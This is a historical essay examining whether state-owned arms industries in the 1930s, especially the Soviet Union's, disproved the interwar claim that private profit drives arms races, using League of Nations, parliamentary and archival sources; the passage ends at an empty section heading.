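# State-owned arms production in the 1930s and the claim that private profit drives arms races

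## What did critics of private arms makers claim, and what did they expect state ownership to do?

Between the two world wars, many people in Europe and the United States came to believe that private arms makers helped to cause arms races. Vickers-Armstrongs in Britain, Schneider-Creusot in France and Krupp in Germany lived at least partly by selling weapons, so critics reasoned that their owners gained when governments feared each other. The critics concluded that only the state should make arms. The Labour Party pressed for this in the British Parliament, the majority of a United States Senate committee recommended something close to it, and four governments proposed it at the League of Nations. In the same decade, the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan and France all rearmed with industries that the state owned, had just taken over or closely directed. Their records can be used to check whether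 state ownership restrains arms races, as the critics hoped.

In an arms race, states raise their military strength in response to one another. Rearmament, in writing on this period, means the growth of armed forces and weapons output in the 1930s after the low levels of the 1920s. A government can rearm without racing anyone, for instance to prepare for a war of its own choosing. The usual measure of the effort is the military burden, which is military spending as a share of national income. The historians Eloranta and Wilson (2010), in *Thwarting the “Merchants of Death” Accusation*, put Britain's at 3.1 per cent in 1920 and 6.5 per cent in 1938. Munitions procurement is a narrower figure that covers the weapons and equipment the forces buy but leaves out pay and upkeep. A country with a large conscript army can therefore carry a heavy burden and still buy few weapons.

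Ownership came in several forms. A state arsenal is an arms plant that the government owns and runs. At a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state pays for and owns the buildings and machines, while a private firm runs the plant for a fee. In a state-directed private industry, firms stay in private hands, but officials largely decide their orders, materials or investment. Nationalization transfers a private firm or plant to the state, with or without compensation. The campaigners of the 1930s mostly asked for a state monopoly, which goes further by forbidding anyone but the state to make arms. Few large countries had one. Eloranta and Wilson point out that Britain and the United States kept large public arsenals alongside their private contractors.

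### The profit-motive theory

The profit-motive theory is the claim that private arms makers, in seeking sales and profit, push states to arm against each other. The Danish, French, Polish and Spanish delegations to the Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in 1932, made a version of this argument in the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933). They argued that a private arms factory, like any other business, seeks a return on its capital, and that it can keep up that return only if demand for arms keeps growing. Because demand can keep growing only while relations between states are strained, they concluded, the factory's owner has a standing interest in strain. The claim that demand must keep growing is doubtful, since a firm can live on steady replacement orders. The opposing delegations also replied that many firms with arms contracts did mostly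 civilian work.

The critics cited Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, in which members had agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections". Campaigners often attributed a similar verdict, and a list of specific charges, to a League commission that reported in 1921. According to the list, arms firms had tried to bribe officials at home and abroad, spread false reports about other countries' military programs, sought control of newspapers, organized international rings that played one country off against another, and formed trusts to push up prices.

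The commission had reached no verdict. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons in April 1934 that its members had set out arguments on both sides and declared themselves unable to decide, and that a widely read pamphlet had printed one side as if it were their conclusions (Hansard 1934, the official record of Parliament's debates). Another minister had made the same correction in 1926 (Hansard 1926), apparently to little effect, since the four delegations at Geneva were still quoting the list in 1933 as examples of the evils of private manufacture. The charges therefore carried more official weight than they deserved, though they were not necessarily false. The Latvian government, which bought from arms firms, told a League enquiry in 1926 that firms had encouraged competition between neighboring states, and had sold off outdated weapons and then come back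 with improved ones.

In March 1934 the American business magazine Fortune brought the theory to a larger public with *Arms and the Men*. The article described a tangle of mines, steelworks, banks and holding companies controlled by a handful of men whose power in some ways exceeded that of the state, though it denied that any "Armament Ring" sat in a soundproof room plotting wars. It cited Basil Zaharoff, the most famous salesman of Vickers, who had made a sale to his native Greece and then used it to frighten Turkey into buying two submarines. It also alleged that the French owners of the Czech arms maker Skoda had helped to pay for Hitler's rise while their newspapers stirred up France against him.

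H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen followed within weeks with *Merchants of Death*, which the Book-of-the-Month Club sponsored, according to *Time*. They argued that arms makers and bankers had manipulated the United States into the First World War to protect their profits, according to CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*. They also warned that an alliance between governments and war industries could leave the arms makers "supreme in economic life and after that in government".

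The Nye Committee, a special committee of the United States Senate under Gerald Nye of North Dakota, held hearings on the munitions industry from September 1934 to February 1936. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Munition Makers* (1936), its members split over the remedy. The majority recommended that the government own plants able to build all its warships and make its gun forgings, shells and armor plate, as well as the army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns. The minority accepted the committee's conclusions but thought strict control would serve peace, defense and economy better than nationalization, except in a few cases. Cost was not an obvious obstacle, since a cable in Papers Past's *United States Programme* reported an estimate given to the committee that the government could make all its own ships, aircraft, small arms and powder with an investment of $47 million.

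The more careful critics claimed less than the book titles suggest. Late in 1934 Clement Attlee, then one of the leaders of the Labour Party, moved in the Commons that Britain immediately ban all private manufacture of arms and let the state produce whatever it needed. In the debate, recorded in Hansard as *Private Manufacture of and Trade in Arms*, he said he was not arguing that private arms makers were the sole or biggest cause of war. He thought the main causes were economic, the result of capitalism and imperialism in a world without government, but that arms firms made matters worse because their owners worked against every attempt at order. He compared them to slum landlords, who had not created the slums alone but obstructed anyone who tried to clear them. According to Boston Public Library's guide to the hearings, the Nye Committee did not hold munitions makers and financiers solely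 responsible either. Someone who takes this view expects state ownership to remove one obstacle to peace but not the other causes of arming, so a single state industry that armed quickly would not be enough to prove them wrong.

### What supporters expected of state ownership

Critics' first hope was that state ownership would remove the profit motive for paying for scares, bribes and newspapers. The four delegations at Geneva added that a government trying to stop a war abroad with an embargo could find its own manufacturers demanding the right to supply one side or both, on the ground that foreign competitors would do so if they held back. State ownership would remove that pressure at home.

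The delegations also expected state ownership to make disarmament easier to verify. Many firms made both weapons and civilian goods, and a government could hide forbidden output from international inspectors in a mixed factory. If only state plants made weapons, inspectors would know where to look, and civilian factories would need some time to convert after a war broke out rather than being ready beforehand. The delegations believed that competition between private makers led to ever more varied and powerful weapons, whereas a disarmament treaty works best with standard types that officials can count and compare. The state would take over production only from the stage at which a product had no peaceful use, so it would make guns but leave steel and chemicals to private firms. Existing arms factories could stay open under state ownership.

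Apart from any effect on peace, British supporters of state ownership said the state would be better at producing arms than private firms. David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run Britain's Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, called for a state monopoly in their evidence to the Royal Commission of 1935–36. According to the summary in Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, Addison argued that private firms had been unable to produce enough for the war and that output rose sufficiently only after the Ministry took control in 1915. Attlee told the Commons that wartime investigators had found excessive profits and poor management at the big firms, and that the price of shells then fell so far that the country saved £400,000 a week. He wanted a core of state plants, supported by many civilian firms with the plans and machinery to switch to arms production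 in an emergency.

These hopes were somewhat harder to reconcile than their holders supposed. If Addison was right, a state that owns its arms plants can arm faster than one that depends on private firms. That helps peace only if the government wants fewer weapons once the private makers are gone. Attlee partly addressed this problem by also asking for international agreement on the size of armaments.

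### Why others expected more arms

The best-known warning came from the same Fortune article that had attacked the arms makers, in a passage reprinted in The Harvard Crimson. Fortune argued that a nation that suppresses its private arms industry can disarm, import all its weapons, or make them itself. If it makes them itself, it has no export trade to keep the plants large and busy in peacetime, yet it must be able to switch to wartime output almost overnight. So it has to produce enough for its own forces to keep all its capacity in use, and the state becomes "a vast arsenal". The article added that this happens even if the nation's leaders only think they must produce on that scale.

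Their second difficulty was scale. Steel and chemical companies made the arms, so a state that wanted the whole munitions business would have to take over most of the essential industries of modern life. They wrote that Russia was the only country without private manufacture and sale of arms.

Someone has to pay for plants that stand idle until a war. The Spectator (1934), a British weekly whose editors saw very grave objections to private manufacture, conceded in May of that year that the system was convenient because private capital maintained the spare plants and saved the government money. Fortune's argument, though, depends on the state giving up exports. A state arsenal can sell abroad as well as a private firm can, and a government that chose to do so would keep its plants busy and retain its foreign customers. Fortune did not address whether that government would then have the same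 interest in other people's quarrels as Zaharoff.

At Geneva the delegations of Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States opposed abolishing private arms manufacture, and several of their reasons resemble Fortune's. They expected countries with private arms firms to build state factories or buy out the existing ones, at heavy cost and with larger military budgets, and countries without arms plants to build some. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 a neutral government could not supply weapons to a country at war, but a private firm in a neutral country could. Without private firms, a state that had no factories of its own would therefore have to stockpile weapons in peacetime. The delegations also thought state plants would be hard to shrink, because a government has obligations to its arsenal workers, while a private firm that loses arms orders can usually move its workers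 to other products. *Arms Manufacture*, a press report in Papers Past, shows that a government speaker used the stockpiling argument again in the debate on Attlee's motion.

The four delegations answered each of these objections. On stockpiles, they replied that no state could exceed the limits that the coming disarmament convention would set for it. On cost, they pointed out that some governments were spending just as much on subsidies to build up private arms firms. On workers, they said that, so far as anyone knew, labor's representatives were not the ones pressing governments to keep arms plants open. The first answer was their best reply to the charge that state ownership would multiply arms factories and stocks, but it depended on the convention. Germany left the Conference in the autumn of 1933 and the convention never came into being, so the supporters lost that reply before any large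 country had tried their proposal.

Turkey's delegation rejected both positions, arguing that countries that produce arms are bound to overdevelop the industry and that an arms race follows whether the state or private firms own the plants. It proposed putting every arms factory in the world under international ownership, spreading the plants so that no country held a complete range of weapons, and giving all states a share in supervising the orders. Persia's delegation would accept the end of private manufacture only if state manufacture also became international. A majority of the committee voted to refer both abolition and internationalization to the Conference's General Commission without discussing the substance of either.

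### The Royal Commission of 1935–36 and Noel-Baker's reply

The British government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, in February 1935 under Sir John Bankes. Its first task, according to the terms of reference held at the National Archives, was to report whether Britain, alone or with other countries, should prohibit the private manufacture of arms and set up a state monopoly. More than fifty organizations, which claimed to speak for over two million people, submitted evidence in favor of a ban.

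The commissioners unanimously rejected state monopoly in their report in the autumn of 1936. They held that a worldwide system of state monopolies was impracticable and that a monopoly in Britain alone "may be practicable; but it is undesirable". The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains their reasoning. An arms industry must be able to expand greatly and fast in an emergency, so the country needs a reserve of special plant and skilled labor well above its peacetime needs. Private industry supplied that reserve in two ways. Foreign orders kept arms plants at work, and civilian factories could switch to arms production, as motor-engine works were already doing by making aircraft engines. Nationalization would have to extend far into ordinary industry to replace the capacity of those civilian factories. *British Findings*, a Papers Past article written before the commission's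 report was published and citing The Times, also gave the danger of bringing arms into politics as a reason.

Some later writers think official pressure influenced the verdict. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, defended the private firms before the Commission, and *Arming All Sides*, a campaign group's history of the arms trade, holds that his warnings about national security kept the commissioners from recommending nationalization. That may be true, but the argument from spare capacity holds up without his warnings, and the Commission went against Hankey on control, which he opposed just as firmly.

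The commissioners recommended that the government take complete responsibility for the arms industry, under a minister with executive powers in peace and war. They wanted state factories to make every type of weapon, as a check on the prices and quality of private firms. They also proposed a ceiling on profits in peacetime and conscription of the industry in wartime. They considered limiting arms by international agreement more important than any of these measures. Kingsley Griffith, a Liberal MP who supported the report, explained why in a Commons speech of November 1936, recorded in Hansard. He said that the temptation to abuse private manufacture comes almost entirely from a market that can expand, and that limiting armaments removes it whoever owns the plants. On this reading, the commissioners attributed the abuses more to growth in governments' orders than to private ownership of the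 factories, which is close to the opposite of the profit-motive theory.

The government accepted the report's rejection of a state monopoly but few of its other recommendations. Within days of publication, Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, cited the report against a Labour member who asked for state control (Hansard, 1936). In a White Paper of 6 May 1937, summarized in Papers Past's *No State Monopoly*, ministers accepted both findings against a state monopoly, judged their existing control of profits adequate and rejected the proposed Ministry of Supply, though Britain created one in 1939. They agreed to stop issuing open export licenses for military aircraft and for bayonets, swords and lances. The Spectator's *The Trade in Arms* (1937) remarked that the government had endorsed every negative conclusion and found good reasons against the positive ones.

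Philip Noel-Baker, the Labour member for Derby, opened the Commons debate on the White Paper on 26 May 1937. He had worked for nearly two years with the president of the Disarmament Conference and had become convinced that arms interests had done all they could to wreck it. His case for state ownership (Hansard, 1937) began with the claims that only governments buy arms and that competition between the makers had mostly disappeared. He concluded that the industry was in effect a public service and a monopoly, in which ordinary salesmanship did only harm. He took care to attack the system, not the people in it.

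He then divided the Commission's report in two. He respected the technical part, on how best to organize supply, but thought it mistaken. His case against it was mainly that Lloyd George and Addison, two of the wartime Ministers of Munitions, agreed with him, and he did not explain how a state industry would keep spare capacity without foreign orders. He said the commissioners should never have written the political part, on whether private manufacture had done the harm its critics alleged, because they had not investigated the question. The evidence was in the firms' own files. Two commissioners had spent a few hours on a few files of one company, Vickers-Armstrongs, and had found a plan to offer a foreign head of state a bribe of £50,000 for larger arms orders.

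This was his strongest point. Because such a small search found such a bad case, the lack of further proof is little evidence that such cases were rare. The bribe itself proves less than he wanted, since nobody paid it and he could only suggest that such a sum might have started an arms race.

Griffith, who spoke next, thought the commissioners had rejected state monopoly because they had an alternative to offer, and that ministers had put the monopoly "back again upon the political map" by rejecting that alternative. Noel-Baker had already promised the House that Labour would abolish private arms manufacture when it could, as he said the French government was then doing.

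## What would count as a test, and who owned the arms plants in each country?

When Noel-Baker made that promise in May 1937, France had been taking over arms plants for less than a year, while the Soviet Union had owned all of its own for much longer. The claims of critics who blamed private arms makers could therefore be checked against real cases. These critics made at least three claims, and whether a case counts for or against them depends on which claim is being tested.

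### Three versions of the theory

The strong version holds that states race because private makers profit from it, and that without private profit they would not race at all. Attlee expressly denied believing this, but a title like *Merchants of Death* suggests it. If it is true, a country with no private arms owners should stay out of arms races, and one clear counterexample would refute it. A defender could reply that a government that owns all its arms plants may still arm because private firms in neighboring countries have frightened or equipped those neighbors. The four delegations at Geneva asked to abolish private manufacture in all countries at once, which nobody has ever tried. The strongest evidence against the strong version would be a country with a state-owned arms industry that armed before any foreign threat could explain it.

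The moderate version of the claim, Attlee's, holds that private profit adds to existing pressures to arm, so state-owned industries should arm more slowly than private ones, other things being equal. A single state-owned industry that armed quickly does not refute this, because the same country might have armed even faster with private makers. A fair test needs two countries that differ only in who owns the arms plants, or one country that changes ownership while its circumstances stay the same. France comes closest to the second case, although the German threat to it was growing in the same years.

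Matched pairs of countries are hard to find. Finland and Sweden were both small Nordic democracies, but Finland founded state factories for gunpowder, cartridges and light machine guns in the 1920s and came to buy most of its weapons from them, while Sweden relied mainly on private makers. Eloranta and Wilson put Finland's military burden in 1938 at 3.8 per cent and Sweden's at 1.7 per cent, the reverse of what one would expect from the moderate version of the claim. But Finland had become independent only in 1917, fought a civil war in 1918 and bordered the Soviet Union. Its state factories also took over a quarter of the country's capital spending on defense between 1932 and 1939. Private business was also involved, because members of the business associations sat on the board that controlled military purchases.

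The export version of the claim concerns salesmen such as Zaharoff. Time's *International Munitions Men* credited him with using one country's order to win a larger one from its potential enemy. If private salesmen spread arms races this way, a state that takes over its arms plants should sell fewer weapons abroad, especially to pairs of rivals.

Figures for 1927 to 1931 that governments gave the League of Nations partly fit this prediction. State plants usually sold at home, but a government could export when it received a large order. Britain's state factories supplied only its own forces, and the arsenals and navy yards of the United States sold almost nothing abroad. In Denmark the state plants exported only percussion caps, worth 6,000 crowns in five years, while the private Dansk Rekylriffel Syndikat, which made machine rifles, sold more than 92 per cent of its output abroad every year.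 Norway is the exception. Its state-owned Raufoss munition works exported 83 per cent of its output by value in 1927 and 79 per cent in 1928, when it was filling a large order from Turkey, but less than 1 per cent in 1930.

Later in the decade, private arms sellers become harder to separate from their governments, because their sales to foreign armies usually had government approval. The League of Nations' *National Control of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) reports that by that year twelve of the fourteen countries it surveyed licensed arms exports in general. Poland required permits for specifically military arms, and the Soviet state had a monopoly of foreign trade.

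### Ownership and planning

The profit-motive theory is about who owns the plants and so has a claim to their profit. Who decides what the plants make is a separate question. The economic historian Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, classified economies by both ownership and planning. The Soviet economy combined public ownership with central planning, while ordinary capitalist economies have neither. Market socialism has public ownership without central planning. Temin placed Nazi Germany in the remaining category, private ownership with central planning, which he thought economists had neglected.

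Temin argued that the difference in ownership mattered little for most decisions in the 1930s. The German state fixed prices, allocated steel and imports and limited dividends to 6 per cent, and in 1934 it took over the Junkers aircraft factory, with compensation, when its owner refused to follow instructions. Eloranta and Wilson, by contrast, suggest that Britain and the United States may have been less committed to private enterprise in buying arms than Nazi Germany, which often privatized. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Temin is mostly describing who controlled output, while Eloranta and Wilson have in mind who owned the plants.

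A test of the profit-motive theory has to consider ownership first. Temin concedes that private ownership still mattered in Germany, where a manager could acquire shares in his firm and leave a fortune to his children, which a Soviet manager could not do. If the Soviet Union and Germany both armed quickly, central planning is a rival explanation, because they had it in common but did not share state ownership of industry.

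Soviet managers also still had a personal interest in output after private ownership was abolished, because they earned bonuses for meeting quantity targets set by planners. The bonuses gave them no obvious reason to frighten the government into bigger orders, since a higher target was harder to meet with the same machines. They did have a reason to ask for more plant, because the state supplied capital free apart from a small depreciation charge. Enterprises asked for as much as they thought they could handle, and planners routinely cut the requests, by as much as 30 or 40 per cent.

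### Who owned the plants

The table below shows ownership and control in seven countries, with separate entries for France before and after its nationalization law of August 1936. Much of it comes from replies that governments sent to the League in the winter of 1932–33, so it describes the start of the decade better than the end.

| Country | Who owned the arms plants | Who chose the output | Who gained from larger orders | Main sources |
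|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The state, entirely | Party leaders and central planners | No owners; managers earned bonuses for meeting targets | League of Nations, 1938; Temin |
| Germany | Mostly private firms; a few state plants, with more from 1934 | Increasingly the state, through contracts and control of materials | Shareholders and managers, with dividends limited | League of Nations, 1933; Temin |
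| Japan | Mostly the government, with a small private part | The government, which also licensed and supervised private makers | Owners of the private part | League of Nations, 1933 |
| France before August 1936 | State arsenals, dockyards and powder works beside many private firms; aircraft makers all private | The government for its own forces; private firms for other customers | Owners of the private firms | League of Nations, 1933 |
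| France after August 1936 | Partly the state, partly private firms | The government, through orders, permits and supervision | Owners of the firms still in private hands | League of Nations, 1938 |
| Britain | State factories and dockyards beside private firms; from 1936 also state-owned plants for car makers to run | The government for its own forces; private firms for exports, under license | Owners of the private firms, with some control of profits | League of Nations, 1933; Eloranta and Wilson |
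| United States | State arsenals and navy yards beside private firms | The government for its own forces; private firms for other customers | Owners of the private firms, with profits on warships and aircraft capped from 1934 | League of Nations, 1933; Eloranta and Wilson |
| Italy | Mostly private firms; state plants did mainly repairs | The government for its own forces; private firms for other customers | Owners of the private firms, some of which also ran state plants | League of Nations, 1933 |

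Of these countries, only the Soviet Union had removed private owners entirely, so it is the only direct test of the strong version of the claim. German industry was mostly private, although people often class Germany with the Soviet Union because both were dictatorships with multi-year plans. The German government told the League in February 1933 that, apart from naval dockyards at Wilhelmshaven and Kiel, its army bought weapons from private firms whose main products were civilian. The largest exception was the Hermann Göring Works, a group of government-owned enterprises that the state founded in 1937.

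The German and Japanese replies need caution. Germany replied that it had no military aircraft industry and exported no arms. Time, writing when Germany was already rearming, described a famous German company as doing a good-sized munitions business with the Far East and South America. The reply may have been true when Berlin sent it, but it soon went out of date. Japan replied that the government owned most of its arms plants but named none, and said that export shares would be difficult to investigate. In 1938 the League's staff left Japan out of their survey because they could not get authoritative information. Japan's row is therefore the least certain in the table.

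Britain refused to list its private arms makers, arguing that even Vickers-Armstrongs spent only part of its time on weapons. France named well over a hundred firms, including some that were barely involved in arms production. A count of private arms makers based on these replies would therefore reflect how each government interpreted the question.

According to Time, Vickers-Armstrongs had subsidiary plants in Italy, Japan, Romania, Spain and the Netherlands, so some orders from those governments could earn profits for British shareholders. In Italy, the state owned a rifle and machine-gun factory in Rome and an artillery works at Pozzuoli, but had granted them as concessions to the private companies Breda and Ansaldo. After the 1933 reply, IRI, a state holding company founded that year, acquired large stakes in Italian heavy industry.

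### The list of March 1935

A larger sample might include other countries that had abolished private arms manufacture. In March 1935 Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, asked the British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, which countries had done so. Simon's written answer, in Hansard (1935), listed seven with an absolute state monopoly: the Soviet Union, Greece, Lithuania, Panama, Persia, Portugal and Venezuela. He added Turkey and Yugoslavia, whose governments granted concessions to private industry, in Yugoslavia's case only for explosives and non-military arms.

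Apart from the Soviet Union, which had not replied to the League, these are the same countries that the League's staff had classed in 1933 as having full monopolies, or monopolies with concessions. Simon probably relied on their summary. But the governments' own replies show that some of these monopolies involved little or no manufacture. Panama and Venezuela had no arms factories, and Lithuania had only repair workshops. Greece perhaps should not have been on the list, since it reported an entirely private cartridge works, and the League's staff had listed it both as a state monopoly and as a country that allowed private manufacture by permit. Portugal did have a real monopoly, with state factories for artillery and ammunition and a ban on using private industry even for repairs.

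The list records laws, and a country that makes no arms gives up nothing by reserving arms-making to the state. It also leaves out places such as India and Chile, which had only state arms factories but no such law. Eight of the nine countries listed stayed out of the great arms race of the 1930s, but this is almost no evidence that state ownership prevents arms races, because none of the eight had the industry to take part. The Soviet Union is the only great power on the list, so it is the only case there that bears on whether large industrial states race without private makers.

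A monopoly on making arms also does not stop a government from buying them. Greece and Turkey, the two customers in the Zaharoff story, both appear in Simon's answer, but neither country's law would have kept out a foreign submarine salesman. The export version of the claim therefore has to be tested on the countries that sell arms.

### What else differed between the countries

Ownership was only one of many differences between these countries, and several of the others could hide its effect or imitate it.

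War aims may matter most. Temin thinks planning in both dictatorships had a mainly military goal, which Soviet heavy industry served. But the Nazis wanted to dominate Europe from the start, while Soviet leaders mainly feared attack, and in 1930 Stalin derided a request for more military spending, saying it would militarize the whole country. A government that intends to conquer its neighbors will arm quickly whoever owns the factories, so Germany's rapid rearmament is weak evidence about private profit unless firms can be shown to have influenced its aims.

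The countries also faced different threats. The Soviet Union faced Japan in the east and later Germany in the west, while the United States had no comparable enemy on its borders. Since the Soviet Union was also the country with full state ownership, a simple comparison with the United States would attribute the effects of geography to ownership.

The type of regime affected how much a government could take from consumers. Temin doubts that taxes alone could have moved so much of the growth in income into heavy industry and war preparation without provoking resistance, and both dictatorships used coercion. In the democracies, voters' suspicion of war profits made ministers and firms cautious. Eloranta and Wilson cite British aircraft makers who feared in 1936 that driving too hard a bargain would lead to nationalization. That threat put them in a different position from private owners who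 did not face it.

The Depression hit the countries unevenly. It left Germany with idle plants that the state could put back to work, so part of the country's growth after 1933 was recovery. During the Depression, the forced collectivization of Soviet agriculture brought famine, but Soviet steel output was higher in 1932 than in 1928. The Soviet Union also started from a much lower level of industry than Germany.

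Rearmament can also lead to state ownership. Britain began setting up "shadow factories" in 1936 because it had decided to rearm. These were state-owned plants that car makers would run to produce aircraft engines. In a comparison of countries, this effect would make state ownership and rapid arming appear together even if state ownership did nothing to cause the arming.

### Timing, level and speed

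"Arming more slowly" can mean starting later, reaching a lower level or growing at a lower rate, and countries can rank differently on each. Eloranta and Wilson have the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan rearming first, by the early 1930s, followed by Britain and France in the middle of the decade and Sweden and the United States later still. Because a late starter begins from a low level, it can have a very high growth rate and still have fewer weapons than a country that began earlier.

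Whether German or Soviet steel output grew faster depends on the starting year, though steel measures industry in general and not weapons. In Temin's figures, German output went from 14.4 million tons in 1928 to 5.7 million in 1932 and 21.9 million in 1938. Soviet output was 4.3, 5.9 and 18.1 million tons in the same years. From 1932 to 1938, German output nearly quadrupled while Soviet output tripled, but from 1928 to 1938, German output grew by about half while Soviet output more than quadrupled.

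The three measures also test different parts of the critics' case. If arms makers pay for war scares, governments with private industries should start sooner. If the makers' lobbying inflates orders, those governments should reach a higher level than the threat requires. Speed is harder to interpret, because it depends on both how well the factories work and how much the government wants. If Addison was right about the First World War, a state industry could grow faster than a private one under the same political pressure. Fortune's warning of a "vast arsenal" is a prediction about the level.

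Even the level of arms production is difficult to compare. Munitions figures cover only the final stage of production, as Temin notes, and leave out the steelworks and machine shops that a government may build first, so a state that spends its early years on capacity appears to be arming less than it is. Soviet weapon prices were also a poor guide to production costs, because planners held the prices of materials below cost and made up the difference with subsidies.

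High figures on all three measures would not prove that a country was in an arms race, because in a race states arm in response to each other. Temin thinks the Soviet economy turned toward military ends partly in response to German rearmament, which fits that definition. He thinks the Nazi leaders wanted a garrison state from the beginning, and such a government would have armed even if its neighbors had not.

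## How fast did the Soviet Union's wholly state-owned industry arm?

According to records from the Soviet archives, a large part of Soviet rearmament came before Hitler took power in January 1933. In *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s*, the economic historians Davies and Harrison (2000) estimate that the armed forces bought nearly six times as many weapons in 1933 as in 1930, and about twenty-one times as many in 1940. Temin thinks Soviet rearmament was partly a reply to Germany's, but if so, most of it should have come after Hitler took power.

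### How the state ordered weapons

By 1932 Stalin's authority was almost absolute. He ruled through the Politburo, a small committee of the Communist Party that made the main decisions about arms. A smaller group turned these decisions into instructions for the government. From 1930 to 1937 this group was a Defense Commission that the party and the government ran jointly, and after that it was a Defense Committee of the government. Its chairman was always someone close to Stalin, such as his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, according to Harrison and Markevich in *Hierarchies and Markets*.

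The defense ministry, under Kliment Voroshilov, bought weapons from factories that belonged to other ministries. Most arms factories came under the ministry of heavy industry from 1932, a new ministry for the defense industry from December 1936, and four ministries for aircraft, armament, ammunition and shipbuilding from January 1939. Harrison and Markevich write that each year Stalin gave the army "a bag of rubles" and told it to buy its guns from industry. The army's plan listed the weapons it would order, while industry's plan set the total value of its output. Planners never fully matched the two, so every winter army officers had to agree with individual factories on what each would make and at what price.

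Harrison and Markevich think Stalin kept the arms factories separate from the army because he could not settle every detail himself and probably did not want a combined military and industrial power that could challenge him. In 1927 the army asked for a say in appointing the factories' managers, and the government refused, according to *Voenpriemka*, Harrison and Simonov's (2000) study of how the army checked and accepted weapons.

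The number of specialized arms factories grew from 43 in 1929 to 183 in 1936 and 218 in 1939, and their workforce grew about tenfold to some 1.2 million by 1940. Barber, Harrison and colleagues (2000) give these figures in *The structure and development of the Soviet defence-industry complex* and explain that planners also assigned wartime tasks to civilian factories, which would convert when war broke out. In peacetime the specialized factories made civilian goods as well as arms, which helped to pay for capacity that the army did not yet need.

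This arrangement weakens Fortune's warning that the need to fill idle plants would turn such a state into "a vast arsenal". The Soviet Union did come to resemble one, but not because it had idle plants to fill. The government kept its plants busy partly with civilian work, which made up 36 per cent of the output of heavy industry's military factories in 1933 and about a fifth of arms factories' output in 1938. By then the army's orders had outgrown the specialized plants, and military work made up 16 per cent of the output of civilian engineering factories.

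### Counting the weapons

Davies and Harrison built their index from records of what the defense ministry bought each year in eighteen categories of ground and air weapons, including fighters, bombers, tanks and guns. They valued each year's purchases at approximate 1937 prices, which keeps inflation from looking like growth, and expressed each year's total as a percentage of the 1937 total.

The index gives all weapons in a category the same weight, although weapons generally improved. The I-5, which made up 90 per cent of fighter orders in 1933, could fly at 286 kilometers an hour, while the I-16, one of the two models that replaced it, could fly at 454. Davies and Harrison therefore regard the index as a lower limit on real growth.

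The index leaves out warships because a ship takes years to build and is recorded only when finished. New ships totaled about 32,000 tons in 1936, 7,000 in 1937 and 49,000 in 1938, and figures that vary this much are a poor measure of how hard the shipyards were working. The index also omits weapons that went to the security police, to factory stocks or abroad.

| Year | Weapons bought (1937 = 100) | Defense spending (million rubles) | Share of state budget (per cent) |
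|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 13.7 | 1,046 (financial year 1929/30) | 7.9 |
| 1931 | 25.0 | 1,790 | 7.1 |
| 1932 | 53.5 | 4,034 | 10.6 |
| 1933 | 80.5 | 4,299 | 10.2 |
| 1934 | 80.8 | 5,393 | 9.7 |
| 1935 | 58.0 | 8,174 | 11.1 |
| 1936 | 94.2 | 14,858 | 16.1 |
| 1937 | 100.0 | 17,481 | 16.5 |
| 1938 | 171.4 | 23,200 | 18.7 |
| 1939 | 246.0 | 39,200 | 25.6 |
| 1940 | 287.8 | 56,752 | 32.6 |

Source: Davies and Harrison

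Soviet arms purchases rose nearly sixfold from 1930 to 1933, by only a quarter from 1933 to 1937, and almost threefold from 1937 to 1940. The early growth was fast partly because it started from a very low level. According to Harrison and Simonov, Soviet industry supplied about 14 tanks and 75 aircraft a month in 1930, and 230 tanks and 880 aircraft a month in 1940. Even so, arms production outpaced civilian industry, which grew only two and a half times between 1928 and 1940.

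The military's share of the state budget is a poor measure of how fast the Soviet Union armed. In 1931 that share fell to 7.1 per cent, its lowest point between the wars, although weapons purchases nearly doubled. The state was taking over so much of the economy that its other spending grew even faster than its military spending.

Soviet military spending rose from 2.4 per cent of gross national product in 1928 to 6.2 per cent in 1937 and 13.0 per cent in 1940. Davies and Harrison take these figures from the economist Abram Bergson, who also calculated the shares at constant 1937 costs, as 1.3, 7.9 and 17.3 per cent. The second series rises more steeply because weapons became cheaper compared with other goods, so the volume of arms grew faster than their cost in terms of those goods.

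### The hidden budgets

From 1931 to 1934 the Soviet government published military spending figures far below the real ones. For 1933 it reported 1,421 million rubles but spent 4,299 million. Barber and colleagues link the deception to the Disarmament Conference at Geneva, in which the Soviet Union was taking part.

Concealment became harder after the Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in September 1934, because the League was preparing to ask members for detailed military budgets. Maxim Litvinov, the foreign minister, twice asked Voroshilov what to submit. On 4 January 1935 the Politburo ruled that the published accounts should show 5 billion rubles for 1934 and 6.5 billion for 1935. A secret finance ministry memorandum that month put actual spending for 1934 at 5.355 billion and the true estimate for 1935 at 7.492 billion. In March Voroshilov refused to give the League figures for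 the previous three years, which could have exposed the earlier falsification. The published and secret figures first agreed in the 1936 budget.

Davies and Harrison think the leaders began hiding less of their military spending because the threat from Japan and Hitler let them justify heavy spending in public and gave them a reason to look strong. Foreign governments that relied on the published accounts would have seen Soviet military spending more than triple between 1933 and 1934, when it had risen by only about a quarter. States in an arms race respond to what they believe about each other, so correcting the earlier false figures could look like a sudden threat.

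The false figures also misled later scholars. The economists Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell did not know about the concealment, and their index showed Soviet arms purchases staying flat from 1930 to 1933, then more than quadrupling in 1934. This made it seem that the Soviet Union started rearming only after Hitler came to power. The archival index shows that most of that growth happened before 1934.

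The Soviet case also shows that a government that owns every arms plant can hide a good deal about them, which bears on the four delegations' hope that state ownership would make disarmament easier to verify. In 1927 the Soviet government replaced the names of its specialized arms factories with numbers, and it later gave many of them postal codes that did not reveal their locations. In March 1935 the Politburo agreed to tell the League more about military spending but withheld most of what the state invested in arms plants, arguing that Western countries did not report private investment in theirs. The planned inspections never took place, so the Soviet case cannot show what inspectors would have found.

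### The setback of 1935 and the surge of 1936

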